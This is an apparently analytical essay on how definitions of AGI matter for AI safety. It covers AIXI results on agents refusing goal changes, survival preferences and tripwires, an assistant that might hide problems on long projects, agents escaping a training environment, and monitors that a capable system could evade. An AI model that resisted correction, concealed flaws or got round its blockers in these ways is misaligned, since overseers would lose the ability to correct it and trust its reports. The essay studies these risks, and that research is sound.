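Deep Blue planned better than Kasparov, but its plans were only about chess. A system that only answers questions could also plan well, so good planning requires neither generality nor autonomy.

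Generality matters because people can respond to a misbehaving system in many ways. If a system could only break into computers, its operators could disconnect it. To get around them, it might have to copy itself elsewhere, earn money or persuade someone to help. This would take a fairly wide range of abilities, but not every human one, such as following a film or decorating a bathroom. In the material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares single out scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation and strategic planning.

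A system can have unintended aims without being general or even good at its task. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of a boat-racing program that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race, because its designers had made a subtle mistake in specifying the reward.

Whether a system can resist correction depends on who is trying to correct it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that supervision gets harder as a system becomes more capable than its overseer. Their example is a person judging whether one of AlphaGo's moves is good. AlphaGo is as narrow as Deep Blue, so people can lose the ability to check a machine's work long before the machine is general.

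A machine can be hard to contain without matching humans at everything. One that matched the median adult at everything would meet several definitions of AGI, but a single ordinary adult would have little chance against a professional security team. A machine that hacked better than nearly every expert, persuaded people about as well as a salesman and couldn't read a map would be much harder to contain, even though it would fail many of the same definitions.

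Speed and the number of copies can matter as much as ability. Everitt and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed, it could do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. Most definitions of AGI don't mention speed or the number of copies, though Amodei's "powerful AI" includes both.

Everitt and colleagues say that Legg and Hutter's measure captures what matters for control, because the more intelligent of two agents with conflicting goals will typically succeed. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the measure adds up performance over every computable environment, while any actual conflict takes place in one. An agent with a lower total could still win a conflict over a computer network if it were very good at networks.

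Cambridge Blog (2017) argues instead that the autonomous systems to worry about are those not intelligent enough to understand the consequences of what they do. Shah and colleagues would call many of the resulting accidents mistakes. In their example, an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Ordinary safety testing helps a good deal with such mistakes, but less with a system that knows what its developers want and does something else.

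Most disagreement about the risk argument is over how likely a system is to have unintended aims and how far it would go to pursue them. A better definition of AGI would not settle either question.

### AIXI as a model for safety theory

Alignment researchers preparing for AGI have to describe a machine they can't examine. Everitt and colleagues defined AGI informally in 2018, but they relied on work with AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, for much of the theory. Nobody knew how engineers would build an AGI, so researchers used AIXI to ask what an extremely capable agent would do regardless of how it worked inside.

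Everitt and several coauthors proved in 2016 that an agent will refuse to have its goal changed under three conditions. The agent must judge possible futures by its current goal, it must be able to predict how the change would affect its later behavior, and the goal itself must not favor the change. For example, a tea-making robot that meets these conditions would refuse to be reprogrammed to want to make coffee, because accepting would lead to less tea.

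Some common learning programs don't meet these conditions. A program that learns which actions lead to reward, without modeling their consequences, doesn't meet the first. Q-learning, a popular method, doesn't meet the second, because it calculates the value of each action as if it will always act optimally afterward, which leaves out the possibility that someone will interrupt or alter it. Someone arguing informally that clever machines protect their goals would probably have missed these exceptions, which are useful to anyone designing a machine that people can correct.

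In the AIXI framework, adding a constant to every reward can change whether an agent prefers to survive, because an agent that ceases to exist gets a reward of 0 from then on. Suppose an agent expects a reward of −0.2 in each of the next ten rounds. Continuing is worth −2 and ceasing to exist is worth 0, so it prefers to cease to exist. If its designers add 1 to every reward, continuing is worth 10 × 0.8, or 8, and it prefers to survive. In a game of fixed length, adding 1 to every reward would not change which strategy is best. Everitt and colleagues report that Martin and colleagues suggested in 2016 using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became intelligent enough to work out how.

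We can't rely on that tripwire for a language model, because it is unclear whether the model treats its own end as a reward of 0, or treats anything as a reward once training is over. A theorem about AIXI applies to a real system only to the extent that the system resembles AIXI, and real systems differ from it in several large ways. AIXI is separate from its environment and exchanges messages with it, whereas a real computer is part of the world and someone can unplug it. AIXI also knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so it would never have to calculate the 50th digit of π. Researchers have extended the framework to cover some of these cases, including agents that are part of their environment.

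Focusing on a single agent with a goal may also obscure another route to AGI. The researcher Eric Drexler argued that AI tools could take over more and more of AI development until the whole process was superhuman, without any part of it being an agent with long-term plans. Everitt and colleagues reply that companies may find agents too useful to resist building, and that a collection of tools might behave like an agent even if none of its parts does.

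### Generalization as the target

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) distinguishes two ways a system can become good at many tasks. Developers can train it separately on each one, or it can handle new tasks by generalizing from what it learned on others. Training on a specific task works well when data is plentiful, as it is for driving, but there are too few chief executives for a machine to learn their job from millions of examples. Ngo expects machines to do such work by generalizing, and he uses "AGI" for systems that generalize well enough to reach human-level performance on a wide range of tasks.

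This approach draws attention to a problem that a list of abilities can hide. If a system's skills carry over to situations its developers never tested, its aims will too, perhaps in a way they didn't expect. For example, an assistant might learn to please its user by training on hour-long tasks, where the best way to please the user is to do good work. On a year-long project, it might be easier to conceal a serious problem until the end. The developers would have seen nothing wrong in training, because an hour was too short for concealment to help.

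Ngo's risk argument has four premises: people will build AIs more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will act autonomously on large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with humanity's, and the AIs will gain power as a result. Because the argument is about AIs that exceed human intelligence, it doesn't matter exactly where human level is.

The emphasis on generalization may lead researchers to pay too little attention to dangerous skills that developers can train directly. Hacking is a likely example, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded, and a system can practice as often as its developers' resources allow. The boundary between training a skill directly and generalizing to it is also rather arbitrary. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, later played against people, whose style was different. Ngo notes that this could count as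 a single task or as generalization from one task to another.

### A stated level of capability

In their 2025 plan for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues prepare for Exceptional AGI, the 99th-percentile grade in *Levels of AGI*. They say they use this level for illustration, and that the risks don't begin at any particular level, because different harms depend on different abilities.

The level mainly helps researchers decide what to work on now. The plan covers agents, systems that reason at length, and systems that form concepts people don't easily understand, but not superintelligence. It would change little if the level were the 95th percentile. For example, one proposal is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The judge needs this help whenever the answers are too hard to check alone, whatever percentile the model has reached.

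Shah and colleagues can postpone planning for superintelligence because they assume that AI abilities won't jump far ahead without a comparable increase in computing power and research effort. If that is right, researchers will see early signs of each new danger before it becomes severe. But progress could still be very fast in calendar time, and the signs might then come only weeks ahead. Shah and colleagues would use AI to speed up safety research as well.

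Shah and colleagues postponed work on goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it reasons or learns after training, partly because models were still poor at learning new things on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI as a test of that skill. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models have since become much better at it, so this reason for postponing the work is dated. Learning small games is very different from changing aims, but Shah and colleagues had recommended watching this skill to notice when goal drift became more plausible. It is probably time to stop postponing work on the problem.

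Shah and colleagues also leave their other central term, "severe harm", informal. They count the permanent destruction of humanity as severe but not a self-driving car crash, and they say that society should decide about the cases in between.

Other research programmes choose targets that are further from human level or more specific about design. Joe Carlsmith writes about aligning full-blown superintelligence, which avoids arguments about borderline cases but is less informative about the systems that researchers will have to manage first. *Foom & Doom 2* concerns "brain-like AGI", a learning system that nobody has invented yet and that would resemble MuZero, a game-playing program, more than a language model. Specifying the design allows more detailed predictions about how the system's aims might go wrong, but many of those predictions may not apply if engineers reach AGI with language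 models instead.

### Replacing the word with specific thresholds

If the risk argument depends on particular abilities, researchers could test for those abilities and stop asking about AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from several other systems that could matter before or after it:

| Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
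| Cyberwarfare AI | Carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Self-sustaining AI | Keep itself running and obtain the resources it needs |
| Recursive AI | Do AI research without people and produce better AI |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all work better and more cheaply than people |

A pandemic AI could be very bad at unrelated work such as accounting. It also wouldn't need autonomy or unintended aims, because a terrorist could supply the aim and do the laboratory work. Anyone who waited for AGI before preparing for such a system might prepare too late. Replacement AI, by contrast, would probably come after AGI, because it would have to do nearly all work, including physical work, and do it cheaply.

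Specific thresholds are also easier to connect to a response. Shah and colleagues describe the usual procedure for misuse. Researchers work out how someone could cause severe harm with a model and which abilities the model would need to have. They build tests for those abilities and decide what score would be worrying. If forecasts suggest a model will soon reach that score, the company prepares its safeguards, and then a team tries to get around them.

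In 2025 Anthropic set thresholds of this kind. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company would add security protections if a model could help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical or biological weapons. It would respond similarly to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

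Companies have a special reason to watch for AI that can do AI research, because such AI affects how much time people have to deal with every other risk. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, who thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be responsible for the biggest innovations in AI. If a machine could do their work, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

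The comparison with an entry-level researcher looked much more exact than "human level" because it named one job at one company. But by February 2026, Anthropic's models were doing too well on most of the relevant tests for the results to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

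By November, Anthropic's policy described the threshold differently. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company could now meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one. Automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

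On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it said in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are consistent because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who asked whether Anthropic had "reached the threshold" could have got either answer.

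Doubling is an exact number, but deciding whether it has happened takes judgment, because people first have to choose how to measure progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic's policy is about progress rather than productivity, and the two clearly differ by a large amount.

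They also have to choose a baseline. Suppose AI had already made Anthropic's research 10 percent faster before October 2025. Compared with research done without AI, the new pace would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1 times as fast, just above the threshold instead of just below it. Nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI, so they can only estimate this correction.

The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers had found most informative.

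People who saw more of the evidence also disagreed. In August Anthropic had said the acceleration was less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated from the private version of the same report that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the findings METR published in November as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

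Anthropic's November decision required another judgment because it rested on a forecast. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Allowing forecasts is reasonable because benchmark results show an acceleration only after much of the research behind it is finished, but outsiders can't check this forecast because they haven't seen it.

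The threshold was still much more useful than a declaration of AGI would have been. A disagreement over whether a factor is 1.97 or 2 is narrow, and both sides know what evidence would help. Anthropic had also decided in advance what the threshold was for. Its plans include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic went further on November 30, announcing that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended in the same announcement.

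### What a list of thresholds can miss

Abilities that look manageable one at a time can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one model finds a weakness in a company's network, another writes convincing emails to its staff, and a third rents servers and keeps the operation going. Each might stay below its own threshold while the three together run an attack. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their plan. If a dangerous ability comes from several easily copied components working together, safeguards on one component won't help much, because an attacker can rebuild that component without the safeguards.

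Testers can't set a threshold for every combination of abilities. Five abilities can form 26 groups of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. Testers can set thresholds for the combinations that seem most dangerous, but only if someone has thought of them. Self-sustaining AI is already one of these combinations, since a system would need several skills to keep itself running.

The OpenAI agents that broke out of their training environment in the summer of 2026 are a partial example. A cybersecurity threshold covers their hacking skill, but testing one model alone might reveal little about what hundreds of agents can do together.

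The idea of general intelligence is vague but still useful here, because it reminds researchers that a system which learns new skills easily may also combine them in ways nobody listed. Everitt and colleagues suspect that the biggest safety problem may be one nobody has thought of yet, which a threshold can't cover.

A loose concept also lets people begin theoretical work before there is anything to test. By 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. He didn't need to know how engineers would build such agents or what score would make them AGI. If researchers had drawn up a list of thresholds in 2008, they would have had to name specific abilities and tests, and they would probably have chosen some of them badly.

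Shah and colleagues compare such early work to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because they couldn't wait for evidence from a test. The comparison somewhat overstates how reliable alignment theory is, since the physicists had well-tested equations and alignment researchers have nothing similar. Early theory about AGI can easily describe the wrong kind of machine, so researchers have to check it again once real systems exist.

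### Which description suits which task

A researcher who wants to prove when an agent would accept being shut down needs a formal model such as AIXI, even if nobody can build it. Someone who studies whether a model's aims stay the same on longer or stranger tasks needs Ngo's distinction between practice and generalization, but doesn't need a threshold for AGI. Engineers who design oversight mainly need to compare a model with the people or other models that check its work. A stated level such as Exceptional AGI helps a large team agree on which problems to work on first.

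Companies need specific thresholds when they decide whether to release a model or let it help build the next one. They make these decisions under deadlines and have a financial interest in the outcome.

Much safety research needs no description of AGI. Everitt and colleagues remark that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" in one research agenda from Berkeley. They also describe work on learning programs that make about a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff in a game. Saunders and colleagues had a person label examples of catastrophic actions, then trained a second program to recognize such actions and block the learning program from taking them. This prevented every catastrophe in simple games and a significant fraction in more complex ones.

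The researchers could measure all of this without asking how intelligent either program was. But they would have to ask that question if they used the same method on a system that could work out what the blocker checked for.
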